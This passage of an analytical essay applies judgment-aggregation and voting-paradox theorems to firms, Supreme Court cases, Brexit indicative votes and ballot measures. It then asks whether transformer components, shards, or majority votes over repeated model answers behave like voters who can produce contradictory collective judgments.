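Disunity is more likely at lower levels of the firm. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve points out that senior managers decide on aircraft sales and know what an accident would do to the company. Lower-level employees may cut costs in ways that make flying slightly less safe, without fully understanding the consequences. Senior managers may suspect this and replace aircraft partly to compensate. If so, they are trying to correct the inconsistency without knowing exactly where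 it is.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University measured accidents instead of fleet changes. According to a summary in Dawn (2015), his study covered all large US commercial airlines operating from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most common when airlines were just meeting their profit targets. The risk fell as airlines moved away from their targets in either direction, according to BYU's account. Managers close to a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it.

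This result supports the general idea that targets direct attention, and the aggregation account gives no reason to expect a peak near a profit target. The result is harder to reconcile with what INSEAD Knowledge calls good evidence that airlines' safety records get worse when their margins are low. Accidents are also so rare that they are only a rough guide to how managers set priorities.

### What evidence about boards would have to show

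Gaba and Greve measured sales, and Madsen measured accidents. Neither measure shows whether the managers' own judgments were consistent, whether they disagreed in the pattern the theorems require, or whether anybody voted. We therefore can't infer from the airline studies whether boards contradict themselves often or rarely.

Direct evidence would have to come from directors' opinions on linked questions, such as whether a takeover target is worth its price, whether the company can afford it, and whether to buy it. Minutes might not be enough. If the chair settles disagreements before the meeting, or the board votes only on whether to buy, the minutes will look consistent even if the directors' opinions on the separate questions would have produced a contradiction. A researcher would need to ask each director about every question beforehand, then see what the board did.

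Firms may also avoid the problem by not delegating linked decisions. Garicano and Rayo cite a study of car dealers by Arruñada and colleagues (2001), which found that manufacturers usually leave pricing and after-sales service to the dealers, who know local conditions. They delegate less where one dealer's decisions affect the others. A manufacturer might delegate less to keep its decisions consistent, but it could equally be trying to stop dealers from harming each other's business.

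On this evidence, incentives, limited information and shifting attention explain more of firms' disunity than the theorems do. Theorists have shown that aggregation can make a firm inconsistent, but the field studies don't show it happening. The theory is more useful for designing a firm. If departments settle linked questions separately and nobody is allowed to overrule them, the firm's plan may be inconsistent even if it pays its managers well and they report their beliefs honestly.

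## States: courts, parliaments and referendums

Most courts, parliaments and electorates decide by majority and count every vote equally, including a chief justice's. They therefore meet the anonymity condition, which firms usually breach, for example when a chief executive overrules a department. States also decide linked questions in separate votes. A legislature may settle taxes in one year and spending in another, courts interpret laws that earlier legislatures passed, and voters sometimes decide a question themselves in a referendum. These procedures are closer to the situation in the theorems than most decisions in a firm are. They are also easier to study, because judges publish their reasons and parliaments publish how each member voted.

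### A majority for the law and none for the reasons

The US Constitution lets federal courts hear lawsuits "between Citizens of different States". In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled that residents of the District of Columbia were not citizens of a state under a law with similar wording. Congress passed a law in 1940 that let federal courts hear their cases too. An insurance company from the District then sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the 1940 law was valid.

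Two arguments could save it. Either the District counts as a state after all, or Congress's power to govern the District allows it to give federal courts cases that are not on the Constitution's list. Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 117*, explains how the votes added up:

| | Is the District a state? | Can Congress go beyond the list? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three justices | no | yes | yes |
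| Two justices | yes | no | yes |
| Four justices | no | no | no |
| **Majority** | **no (7–2)** | **no (6–3)** | **yes (5–4)** |

The justices never voted on the two arguments separately. Cohen writes in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* that they vote on the outcome of a case and then write opinions to support it, which amounts to a conclusion-based rule. But lower courts look to those opinions for guidance, and the opinions contain a majority for the law but majorities against each of the two arguments for it.

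A legislature can avoid this incoherence by not voting on its reasons, but that is harder for a court that has to explain its rulings.

If we count the opinions as votes, *Tidewater* meets all four conditions for attributing the clash to aggregation. The questions were linked, different majorities answered them, each justice's own position was consistent, and no higher court could remove the clash. It could have happened even if every justice had been careful, well informed and well paid.

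### A justice who changed sides

Oreste Fulminante, in prison on a weapons charge, told another inmate that he had murdered his stepdaughter. The inmate was an FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. An Arizona court admitted the confession as evidence and sentenced Fulminante to death.

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether Fulminante's confession was coerced, whether using a coerced confession can ever be a "harmless error" (one that made no difference to the verdict), and whether it was harmless in this case. Fulminante would get a new trial if the confession was coerced, unless such an error can be harmless and this one was.

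| | Coerced? | Can the error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, by their own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no view | no |
| **Majority** | **yes (5–4)** | **yes (5–4)** | **no (5–3)** | **no (5–4)** |

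Five justices, by their own reasoning, would have let the conviction stand, but the majority answers to the three questions required a new trial. Kennedy noticed that no single majority agreed on all three. To give the Arizona court a clear instruction in a death penalty case, he accepted the majority's finding of coercion and voted for a new trial, so the court ordered one by five votes to four. *Fulminante* therefore has the pattern that the theorems require, but it fails the last part of the test because Kennedy's vote removed the clash.

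Justice White had done something similar in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), which has the same structure as the contract case but with nine judges. A state would have to help pay for cleaning up pollution if a federal statute allowed such claims and the Constitution allowed the statute. Four justices accepted both premises, Scalia accepted only the one about the statute, White accepted only the one about the Constitution, and three accepted neither. Each premise had five supporters, but only four justices thought the state was liable. White then deferred to the majority on the statute, and the state lost.

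Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, points out that Scalia could have deferred on the Constitution in the same way, but dissented. Neither justice explained the difference. Rogers thinks that judges should never vote against their own analysis, because this makes the law less determinate. A stronger worry may be that a justice in White's position, who can see how the others have voted, can choose the winner by choosing between the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. But when a justice defers as White did, lower courts get a ruling that matches the reasons a majority accepts, which *Tidewater* didn't give them.

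### How many cases there are

Rogers found about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have changed the result by deferring to the majority on one issue. All the justices had stated their views on both issues in only 14 of these cases, or possibly 16. Cohen combined Rogers's list with those of other scholars and counted up to twenty voting paradoxes, then added eleven of a new kind, in which the extra issue is whether to overrule a precedent.

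Cohen's main example is *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007). The lawyers argued a single issue, whether taxpayers could sue the executive branch for spending money on religion. An earlier case, *Flast v. Cohen*, had let taxpayers challenge some spending by Congress. Seven justices wanted to keep *Flast*, and six thought it covered the executive branch too, but five ruled that the taxpayers couldn't sue. Nearly any case that depends on a precedent could divide a court like this. Nine of Cohen's eleven cases concern the Constitution, where justices feel freer to reject precedents.

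Even so, the two lists together contain at most 31 cases from the Court's whole history. In List's probability model, a court of nine would contradict itself about 20 per cent of the time if its members were equally likely to hold each of the four consistent judgment sets in the contract case. Real courts don't fit these assumptions, because justices often agree, many cases don't depend on two separate issues, and justices who agree on one issue tend to agree on the next.

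The lists probably miss some contradictions too. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care. Four of them thought it took the company's property without compensation, and the fifth thought it violated due process. Five justices rejected the property argument and eight rejected the due process argument. But four of those eight said they did not need to decide the due process question, and showed their low opinion of the argument only in passing. If they had said nothing about it, nobody could have counted the case as a contradiction.

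Cohen expects many more examples in other American courts, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* discusses one from a federal appeals court. *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* analyses two Supreme Court cases from June 2021 in which justices again voted against the outcome that their own opinions implied.

### The House of Commons rejects everything

By late March 2019 the British House of Commons had twice rejected the government's agreement for leaving the European Union, by 230 votes and then by 149, according to The New World's *What did we learn from the indicative votes*. Members then spent two days voting on other options and rejected all of them. The March results below come from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019), and the April results come from its *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

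| Option | 27 March (for–against) | 1 April (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Public vote to confirm any agreement | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Common Market 2.0 (single market and a customs union) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Revocation to avoid leaving without an agreement | 184–293 | 191–292 |
| Labour's plan | 237–307 | |
| Leaving without an agreement | 160–400 | |
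| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139–422 | |
| Membership of EFTA and the EEA | 65–377 | |

Rejecting every option on a list is inconsistent only if the list is exhaustive, so this result is not necessarily a contradiction, even though something had to happen. A true discursive dilemma would arise if there were only three possible outcomes and three equal camps each wanted a different one. Every outcome would then lose by two to one, although each member accepted one of them and everyone agreed that one had to happen.

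The Commons list did not cover every option. The Speaker selected eight of the sixteen proposals members submitted in March, and four of eight in April. The government's own agreement wasn't among those selected, so a member who wanted it could consistently reject all of them. Delay was also possible. PoliticsHome's *Indicative votes in numbers* explains that the April motion on revocation would have made the government delay Brexit before taking any further step.

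Many of the options were compatible, so a member could support a customs union and also want the public to confirm it. Members cast 1,505 votes in favour of the various options in March, more than two for every seat in the House.

The Commons came closest to contradicting itself on three broader choices. If the deadline had been final, with no time left to negotiate, the country could only have accepted the government's agreement, left without one, or cancelled its departure. The Commons had voted against all three. But the motion on cancelling was conditional, and a member might have opposed committing the government in advance while still preferring cancellation to leaving without an agreement.

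The members' real views are also hard to know. ConservativeHome (2019) noticed that some supporters of Common Market 2.0 and of a second referendum voted against each other's proposals. They may have disliked those proposals or wanted to eliminate the competition. TheyWorkForYou's *EU Withdrawal and Future Relationship Votes* (2019) lists 113 members as absent from the March vote on a customs union, which failed by only a handful of votes. The episode fails the first part of the test because the options weren't linked tightly enough, and we can't tell from the record whether the members' own views were consistent.

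### California's environmental ballot

In 1990 Californians voted on three related environmental measures, accepting two and rejecting the third. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, which found that less than 6 per cent of sampled voters had chosen that combination. If voters had divided evenly among the eight possible combinations, each would have had 12.5 per cent.

Such a result doesn't require strange voters. Here is an invented electorate that would produce it:

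| Share of voters | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| 35% | no | no | no |
| 10% | yes | no | no |
| 9% | no | yes | no |
| 6% | yes | yes | no |
| **Result** | **yes (56%)** | **yes (55%)** | **no (60%)** |

Three quarters of these voters want either all the measures or none, but the result is a mixture that only 6 per cent chose.

That may be bad policy, but it isn't a contradiction, because a state can consistently adopt two measures and reject a third. List says a contradiction would have required either a fourth question on whether to adopt that exact combination, which voters would presumably have rejected, or a further decision that used the three answers as premises. The ballot had neither, so it fails the first part of the test.

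A separate vote on each measure causes another problem if people's views on one measure depend on whether the others pass. Someone who wants a clean-up fund only if polluters pay for it has to guess whether the tax on polluters will pass, so a voter with consistent views may cast a ballot that looks confused.

Elections can clash with referendums in a similar way. List mentions a relative of the doctrinal paradox known as Ostrogorski's paradox, which five voters are enough to illustrate. Each votes for the party they agree with on most issues:

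| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Party X | Party X | Party Y | Party X |
| Voter 2 | Party X | Party Y | Party X | Party X |
| Voter 3 | Party Y | Party X | Party X | Party X |
| Voters 4 and 5 | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y |
| **Majority** | **Party Y** | **Party Y** | **Party Y** | **Party X** |

Party X wins the election but would lose a referendum on every item in its programme. As in California, there is no logical contradiction unless voters or the constitution also require the winning party to carry out its programme.

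### The dispute over voting cycles

Condorcet's cycles of majority preference would also leave a state without a single goal. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that majority voting is so open to cycles and manipulation that we can't treat its results as the will of the people. Gerry Mackie later re-examined several supposed historical cycles and disputed them. List cites Mackie's critique and finds a "striking lack of empirical evidence" for cycles.

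The mathematics gives some reason to side with Mackie. If all six rankings of three options are equally likely, three voters produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6 per cent, and the chance rises only to about 8.8 per cent in a very large electorate. The equivalent figures for contradictions in the contract case are 9.4 per cent for three people and 25 per cent for a very large group.

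Real electorates lean one way or another, and List worked out which leanings make a cycle almost certain as the number of voters grows. If thousands of voters faced the town council's choice between a library, a pool and a clinic, two conditions would have to hold. First, the rankings library-pool-clinic, pool-clinic-library and clinic-library-pool must each be more common than its exact reverse, or each be less common. Second, none of these three differences in frequency may be larger than the other two combined. Most departures from perfect balance break at least one of these conditions, and the chance of a cycle then usually falls towards zero.

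It is hard to prove that a cycle occurred, because few institutions ask people to rank all the options. Cohen thinks *Hein* may conceal one. The justices could have overruled *Flast*, kept it for Congress alone, or extended it to the executive branch. Suppose they ranked these options as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two justices | overrule | extend | keep as it is |
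| Three justices | keep as it is | overrule | extend |
| Four justices | extend | keep as it is | overrule |

If the three justices in the middle row preferred overruling *Flast* to extending it, there is a cycle, because keeping *Flast* as it was beats overruling it by seven to two, overruling beats extending by five to four, and extending beats keeping by six to three. If they preferred extending it to overruling it, extending beats both alternatives and there is no cycle. We can't tell from their opinion which they preferred. Historians face the same difficulty with parliaments, and the Brexit votes can't show a cycle either, because members never voted on one option against another.

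*Five to Four* quotes a reply by Dan Farber and Philip Frickey to the more pessimistic view of legislatures. They argue that if majority voting inevitably led to chaos, then appeal courts, which also use it, would be "equally bankrupt". Precedent, however, gives courts a protection that legislatures mostly lack. Cohen describes the legal scholar Maxwell Stearns's argument that it prevents cycles by ruling out options that earlier courts rejected. The drawback is path dependence, since the order in which cases arrive then shapes the law.

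### Other sources of inconsistent policy

Much inconsistent policy arises without contradictory majorities. Graham Allison, who studied the Cuban missile crisis, described government action as partly the result of bargaining between officials with different positions and interests. Suppose that the agriculture ministry pays farmers to drain wetlands and the environment ministry pays them to restore wetlands. Each minister may have agreed to the other's programme in return for support for their own. In that case, the cabinet settled both questions as a package and accepted the inconsistency as part of the deal, so the example fails the second part of the test. If bargaining explains the policy, the policy should also change when one of the ministers loses influence, even if everyone's opinions about wetlands stay the same.

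Constitutions also divide power on purpose. In *Tidewater*, Frankfurter wrote that the framers had set exact limits on judicial power to guard against both the courts and Congress. If Congress passes a law and the courts refuse to apply it, the state acts inconsistently because its branches decide separately, like a firm whose departments each decide for themselves. Still, separating powers makes real aggregation failures harder to repair, because no one can overrule all the bodies involved.

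Majorities also change. In the five days between the two Commons votes on a customs union, support rose by nine votes and opposition by four. Another shift of that size could have carried the proposal, and a few absences could then have defeated it again. Over decades, elections replace all the members, while laws passed by different majorities remain in force together. List and Pettit's party, by contrast, contradicted itself between January and September without anyone changing their mind. We could blame aggregation for a clash between a 1980 law and a 2020 law only by showing that the same pattern of opinion lay behind both, which is rarely plausible.

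The voters themselves may also be inconsistent. If most voters each want lower taxes, higher spending and no borrowing, a state that adopts all three policies reproduces their inconsistency.

Published totals alone are sometimes enough to show that some voters were inconsistent. Suppose the three demands can't all be met, and 60 per cent of voters support each. Then 40 per cent refuse each demand, and the refusals add up to 120 per cent, so every voter could be refusing at least one demand and the contradiction could come entirely from aggregation. If 80 per cent support each, the refusals add up to only 60 per cent, so at least 40 per cent of voters must support all three.

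## Whether the parts of one trained network can count as voters

Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that a capable enough system will pursue a single goal and always choose whatever serves it best. Firms and states look like evidence against this. They can do far more than any one person, and some have lasted for centuries, yet they still undercut their own policies and change their priorities. Perhaps greater capability won't turn AI systems into single-goal maximisers either.

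How much we can learn about trained networks from the history of firms and states depends on what keeps organisations disunited. If the cause is the way they combine their members' judgments, and nothing inside a trained network combines judgments in this way, then we can learn little about the network from that history.

A network's components, such as the attention heads of a language model, might serve as the judges. So might shards, the context-dependent motivations that some researchers think training produces.

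### Components that add to a running total

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feedforward block, which processes the result. These components add their outputs to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every word in the vocabulary. The higher a word's score, the more probable it is.

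Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, works through a tiny transformer that has read "The quick brown" and has six possible continuations. Three of them get these scores:

| | "brown" | "fox" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feedforward block | 0.13 | −0.195 | −0.075 |
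| **Total** | **1.13** | **1.305** | **0.525** |
| **Probability** | **26.5%** | **31.6%** | **14.5%** |

The most probable word is "fox". If each row instead had one vote for the word it raised most, four words would tie, because the feedforward block raises "quick" more than any word in the table. Adding the scores avoids the tie by using the size of each contribution. Head 2 raises the score of "dog" and doesn't change the others, so it also has nothing like a judge's set of opinions.

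### Shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain how people, and perhaps AI systems trained by reward, acquire values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. For example, a baby who enjoys some juice becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. In time the baby develops a juice shard, which affects what the baby does when juice is nearby but has little effect otherwise.

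In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, LawrenceC explains that shards make "bids" to a planner rather than voting on actions. A shard bids by influencing the planner in ways that have led to the right sort of plan before. For example, if remembering juice has tended to make a baby plan to get some, learning strengthens the juice shard's tendency to bring up that memory. LawrenceC adds that, unlike the subagents in some other theories, a shard needn't be a rational agent and by default does no planning of its own.

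The theory is informal, and precise predictions are hard to derive from it. Applied to a given language model, it may amount to little more than the claim that different situations bring out different learned tendencies.

### The conditions, one by one

Neither components nor shards fit the theorems well:

| Condition | Components | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| Members have consistent and complete judgment sets | No. A component adds graded amounts to some scores and may leave others alone. | No. A shard favours certain plans in certain situations and is otherwise inactive. |
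| Universal domain | No. Training limits which combinations of signals occur. | No. Experience limits which shards exist and which are active together. |
| Anonymity | No. Learned weights give some components more influence. | No. Reinforcement makes some shards stronger. |
| Independence, and therefore systematicity | No. Later layers can combine information about several questions. | No. The planner can compare whole plans. |
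| Unanimity preservation | Not guaranteed. Later layers can reverse what earlier ones favoured. | Not guaranteed. The planner may find no workable plan of the kind favoured. |
| Collective rationality | Not guaranteed. | Not guaranteed. |

Unequal weights matter less than some of the other failures. They wouldn't free a network from the theorems on their own, because giving up anonymity still leaves only dictatorships on the same agendas. The shareholders with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a company contradicted themselves as a group, just as the three judges did.

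The parts of a network lack complete judgment sets, but real committee members also have gaps and contradictions in their views. The theorems still apply to a committee's rule if it must also work for members whose judgments are complete and consistent. A network's way of combining signals does not have to meet this requirement. Training adjusts what each component contributes and how later layers use it at the same time, so the combination only has to work for the components that training produces alongside it.

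Independence makes the biggest difference. Suppose that a network has to answer the court's three questions, that a positive total means yes, and that its components contribute as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Component 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Component 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** | **+1.5** | **−0.5** |
| **Answer** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

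This is the court's contradiction with unequal weights. A component in a later layer could prevent it by reading the totals for the contract and the breach, then adding 5 to the total for liability if both are positive and subtracting 5 otherwise. As long as the other three components have the strengths shown, they cannot outweigh this one, so the answers are always consistent. The network would in effect have learned the premise-based rule, which violates independence. Training could produce such a component if it included enough linked questions.

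A language model that answers all three questions in one reply can also make its answers consistent, because it reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. Its answer on liability can therefore take account of the other two. This method resembles a sequential priority rule, and the order of the questions can likewise affect the result. This method doesn't help if the questions come up in separate conversations.

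### Nobody to treat fairly

Groups have good reasons to want the conditions that can make their judgments incoherent. Judges on a court are equals, so their votes should count equally. Members of an organisation expect its decisions to respond to their opinions. Independence protects them from a chair who manipulates the agenda and from colleagues who misreport their own views.

None of this applies to attention heads. Training can reduce a head's influence to zero without wronging anyone, and a head has no preferred verdict to promote by misreporting. If a single component determined every answer, the only objection would be that the answers might be worse.

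Accuracy is a reason for a network to respond to its parts, because ignoring an informative component wastes information. But accuracy is also a reason to give more weight to more reliable components, which violates anonymity, and to use evidence about the breach when answering the question about liability, which violates independence.

The theorems would still apply to a network that met their conditions, even if nobody had a reason to want those conditions met. But a network might lose nothing by ignoring most of its components to become coherent, whereas a company that did this with its directors would lose something its members value. The closest thing to a fair vote in AI is when someone collects many answers from a model and takes the majority, which happens outside the network.

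### Contradictions without disagreement

Graded signals don't guarantee consistent answers. Averaged probabilities are coherent, but a group that accepts every proposition with an average probability above one half can still contradict itself. Transformers add their components' scores rather than averaging probabilities. Karpowicz shows that this has the same effect as multiplying the components' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one.

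This is close to the geometric method that Dietrich recommends for combining a group's beliefs. But in his method the members' weights add up to one, whereas in a transformer every component counts in full. If ten components draw on the same piece of evidence, the network counts it ten times.

An invented case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that several components agree that the contract and the breach each have a 70 per cent chance of being real, and that the two are independent, so that liability has a 49 per cent chance. The network combines their probabilities for each question separately:

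| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Two components | 84% | 84% | 48% |
| Ten components | almost 100% | almost 100% | 40% |

With one component, the probabilities are coherent, but converting them to yes-or-no answers produces a contradiction. With two components, the probabilities are incoherent. Each premise has about a 15.5 per cent chance of being false, so liability should have a probability of at least 69 per cent, but the network gives it a lower one. With ten components, the network gives both premises a probability close to 1 and still answers no on liability.

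The components agree about everything, so this isn't a discursive dilemma, which requires members who disagree. Real components probably don't hold a separate probability for each question either. But a network can contradict itself even if its parts don't disagree the way judges on a divided court do.

### One person with several criteria

Arrow's theorem may apply to a single mind even though a mind has no voters. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986), in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*, applied Arrow's conditions to one decision-maker with several criteria. Each criterion gives a ranking of the options, which takes the place of a voter's ranking.

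Suppose that someone is choosing between three flats:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Commute | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Most of the person's criteria rank A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank C above A, which is Condorcet's cycle within one person. If the person's way of combining the criteria must meet Arrow's conditions, one criterion has to determine the whole ranking.

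The philosopher Susan Hurley had already objected to this kind of argument in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985). Arrow's theorem relies on comparing what a rule does when the rankings change and the options stay the same, as when voters change their minds about a fixed set of candidates. But how a criterion ranks the flats depends on what the flats are like. If A costs 800 euros a month and B costs 1,000, then A is better on rent, and it makes no sense to ask what the person should do if B were better on rent at those same prices.

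Some later versions of Arrow's theorem need only one set of rankings. They assume instead that if the criteria rank two pairs of options in the same pattern, the person must rank both pairs the same way. According to Binder's *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), Hurley argued that these versions have a similar flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* also rejects the assumption because it excludes relevant information about the options. For instance, one flat may be 500 euros cheaper than its rival but have a commute one minute longer, while another is five euros cheaper than its rival but has a commute an hour longer. Price and commute rank both pairs in the same pattern, but most people would choose the cheaper flat only in the first pair.

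Binder nevertheless keeps universal domain when asking how a person with several identities, such as parent and professional, can form one overall preference. One reason is that the procedure should work for people with different values. Even then, a person can reach a consistent ranking if their values overlap in the right way.

Binder's reason is weaker for a trained network, which only has to work with its own parts, but Hurley's objection applies well. The weights and the input fix every component's contribution, so Head 1 could raise "dog" instead of "fox" only in a different network or on a different sentence.

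The person choosing a flat can also escape the cycle by using more than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that ranks options by their median grade, which meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Suppose the flats get these grades:

| | Rent | Commute | Size | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | excellent | terrible | good | **good** |
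| Flat B | acceptable | excellent | terrible | **acceptable** |
| Flat C | terrible | poor | excellent | **poor** |

Each criterion ranks the flats as before, but the cycle is gone and A comes first. The method assumes that an "excellent" rent is as good as an "excellent" size, which people may find hard to judge. A transformer doesn't have this difficulty, because all its components add to the same scores and so use a common scale.

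Older AI programs with hand-written rules had a problem closer to the court's. Many used default rules, which hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, if Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not, the rules lead to conflicting conclusions about Richard Nixon, who was both. Doyle and Wellman asked whether one theory could unify all the different ways of reasoning with such rules. In these programs, people write the rules first and then look for a way to reconcile them, whereas training shapes a network's parts and how they combine at the same time.

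### An impossibility theorem for language models

Karpowicz's main claim is that language models face an impossibility of their own. It concerns hallucination, in which a model produces statements that are false or that its information doesn't support. Suppose a model has information that two countries held trade talks, but none about the outcome. It can decline to answer, give the little it has, or invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15 per cent. Each option lacks something we want from a good answer.

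Karpowicz models the network as an auction in which components with private knowledge compete to shape the answer, and asks for four things:

- Reporting honestly is always a component's best policy, whatever the others report.
- The charges and credits that the components receive add up to zero. Karpowicz intends this to rule out confidence that comes from nowhere.
- Every component with relevant knowledge gains, or at least doesn't lose, by taking part.
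- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

The proof uses a result about auctions and similar schemes. To make honest reporting always the best choice for each participant and still reach the best outcome, a scheme has to charge each participant according to how its report affects the others. Karpowicz proves that under certain conditions these charges can't always add up to zero, so the four requirements can't all hold.

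The problem arises only if all the components share some relevant fact and each one affects the result. If even one has no effect, the charges to the rest can balance. In a model with so many components, it seems likely that at least one has no effect on most questions. The problem also disappears if some possible answer would state the whole relevant truth, or if honesty only has to be the best policy on average.

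A network's components also probably don't take part in anything like an auction. Karpowicz interprets a component's gains as the strength of its activation, and its charges as costs such as penalties during training. But a component doesn't choose what to report, and training can change its output directly, without any incentive for honest reporting. Karpowicz leaves testing on real models to later work.

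Even if the model fitted, it would describe a different problem from the court's. The court's problem arises because the judges disagree, whereas Karpowicz's obstacle arises from knowledge that the components share.

Two further theorems set the auction aside and compare the error of the combined forecast with the average error of its components. Suppose one component gave the word that actually comes next a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1. On a standard measure of error, the two components score 1.20 on average, while their averaged forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference as confidence that the components didn't supply. A network that averages forecasts has a gap of this kind whenever its components disagree about the next word. If the network adds scores instead, as transformers do, the corresponding gap is always positive, even when the components agree.

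In the fox example, the gap is about 5.56, although "fox" is the right answer. If we count the two heads as a single component, the gap falls to about 3.73, but every word keeps the same probability. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on how we divide up the network and that it doesn't show an answer to be false. He also explicitly presents the comparison with Arrow's theorem as only an analogy. Because the gap changes when we redraw the boundaries between components, we can't use it to determine whether those components are voters.

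### List's comparison with group agents

List thinks of group agents as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware. Both combine information from different sources, and both must be rational as wholes to work well. List only mentions these technical parallels and leaves them for others to investigate, though they might suggest that the impossibility theorems apply to both.

List also acknowledges having no impossibility result for AI systems like the one for groups, but argues that none is needed to show that an AI system's agency isn't just that of the people who design and run it. A group consists of its members, so its attitudes depend on theirs, and it takes a theorem to show that the group's attitudes aren't simply the members' attitudes added up. An AI system doesn't consist of its designers. They help to create it, much as parents help to make their children who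 they are, and an adult child is still a separate agent.

List and Pettit's argument about groups starts from members who already have judgments of their own. A trained network's parts have no judgments, although what the network does depends on them as completely as a company's decisions depend on its people. An attention head that raises the score of "dog", for example, has no opinion about dogs, so the heads have no opinions for the network's judgments to match or depart from.

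### What training would have to do

In the evidence from organisations, incentives, bargaining, limited information and shifting attention seem to explain more of the disunity of firms and states than aggregation does. Some of these causes apply to networks better than others. A purchasing manager may buy expensive parts to earn a bonus, but an attention head has no reward separate from the network's score in training. Shifting attention applies more easily, because different inputs can activate different tendencies in a network, much as Cyert and March's firm pursues different goals at different times.

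Training on a single score also doesn't have to produce a single goal. For example, training might reward a model for short answers in conversation and thorough ones in research reports. The model can do well at both without learning how much thoroughness is worth giving up for brevity. It would then have no fixed ranking of the two in any new situation where they conflict.

People who discuss shard theory disagree about whether such a patchwork would last. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects greater intelligence and reflection to turn later systems into maximisers by default. Another has argued that more agent-like shards would eventually take control, a claim that is also one of the nine theses LawrenceC lists.

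In the theorems' terms, a shard that came to control the network would be a dictator. Groups reject dictatorship because it is unfair to the other members, but that objection doesn't apply to a network. A network could therefore become unified in a way that most organisations would find unacceptable, though this doesn't mean that it will. Even if it avoids the court's problem, it could still lack a settled way of trading one goal against another, as the university does with research and teaching.

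## Majority votes over a model's answers and over human ratings

A trained network may contain no voters, but people often combine judgments when they use, train or evaluate one. They ask a model the same question repeatedly and keep the most common answer, train models on ratings from many people who disagree, and use panels of several models to judge other models' work.

### Asking one model many times

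A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answer to a question can change from one attempt to the next. Developers often collect several answers and take a vote, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes as the default method. Researchers call this self-consistency, but the name is misleading for linked questions, because the vote settles each question separately and the winning answers can contradict each other.

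Suppose a company asks a model whether a supplier can deliver on time, whether its price fits the budget, and whether both are true. Each reply answers all three questions consistently, and three sets of answers are equally likely:

| | On time? | Within budget? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the replies | yes | yes | yes |
| A third of the replies | yes | no | no |
| A third of the replies | no | yes | no |
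| **Most common answer** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The replies correspond to the three judges. The company gives them equal weight and decides each question only by the answers to that question, so it reaches the same contradiction as the court.

The chance of a contradiction rises with the number of replies, from 22 per cent with three to 92 per cent with 31, and a contradiction is almost certain with 101. List assumes that members are independent and interchangeable, which is doubtful for a court but exactly right for replies that one model gives to the same prompt in separate conversations.

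If the company asks each question in a separate conversation, no reply contains a whole judgment set, so the replies can't be treated as consistent voters. The totals can still reveal inconsistency. If 80 per cent of replies say the supplier is on time and 80 per cent say it is within budget, but only 40 per cent say it is both, the model isn't merely switching between consistent views. If it were, at least 60 per cent should say both.

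A vote can also be consistent and wrong. Unlike a contradiction, which requires several linked questions, this failure can occur on a single one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most hard science problems. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote over 64 replies is right only about 5 per cent of the time. The paper also found that agreement among a few replies didn't reliably show which problems were safe to vote on.

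### Voting on whole sets of answers

The company could instead treat each reply as a single ballot and keep the most common set of answers. Dietrich and List call this the global plurality rule. It never produces a contradiction if each reply is consistent. In this example, however, it produces a three-way tie, and a slight change in the model could make any of the three sets win with just over a third of the replies.

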